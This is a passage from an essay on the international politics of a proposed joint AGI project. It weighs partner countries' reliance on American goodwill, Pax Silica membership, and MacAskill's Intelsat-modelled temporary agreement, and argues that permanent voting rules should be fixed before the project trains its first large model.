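The partners would therefore have to rely heavily on American goodwill, and recent events give them reason to be careful. All eight were in the top tier of the diffusion rule, but within four months of announcing it, the US government was preparing to repeal it under Trump (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Trump also threatened Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, among other countries, with tariffs over Greenland. A writer in Current Affairs objects to Amodei's entente because it would give terrible power to an American government that the writer considers dangerous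 in its own right.

At least five of the eight have joined Pax Silica despite distrust, but it requires little of its members and they can leave easily. An AGI project would require these countries to give up their own frontier training, and perhaps to commit their chips and machines to a body that Washington controlled.

MacAskill would make his first agreement temporary, as Intelsat's was, with permanent terms due within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners still had telephone traffic and ground stations to bargain with when they renegotiated. If AGI had already given the United States its own chip factories and a decisive military lead, the other founders would have very little to offer or withhold. They would do better to settle the permanent voting rules before the project trained its first large model.
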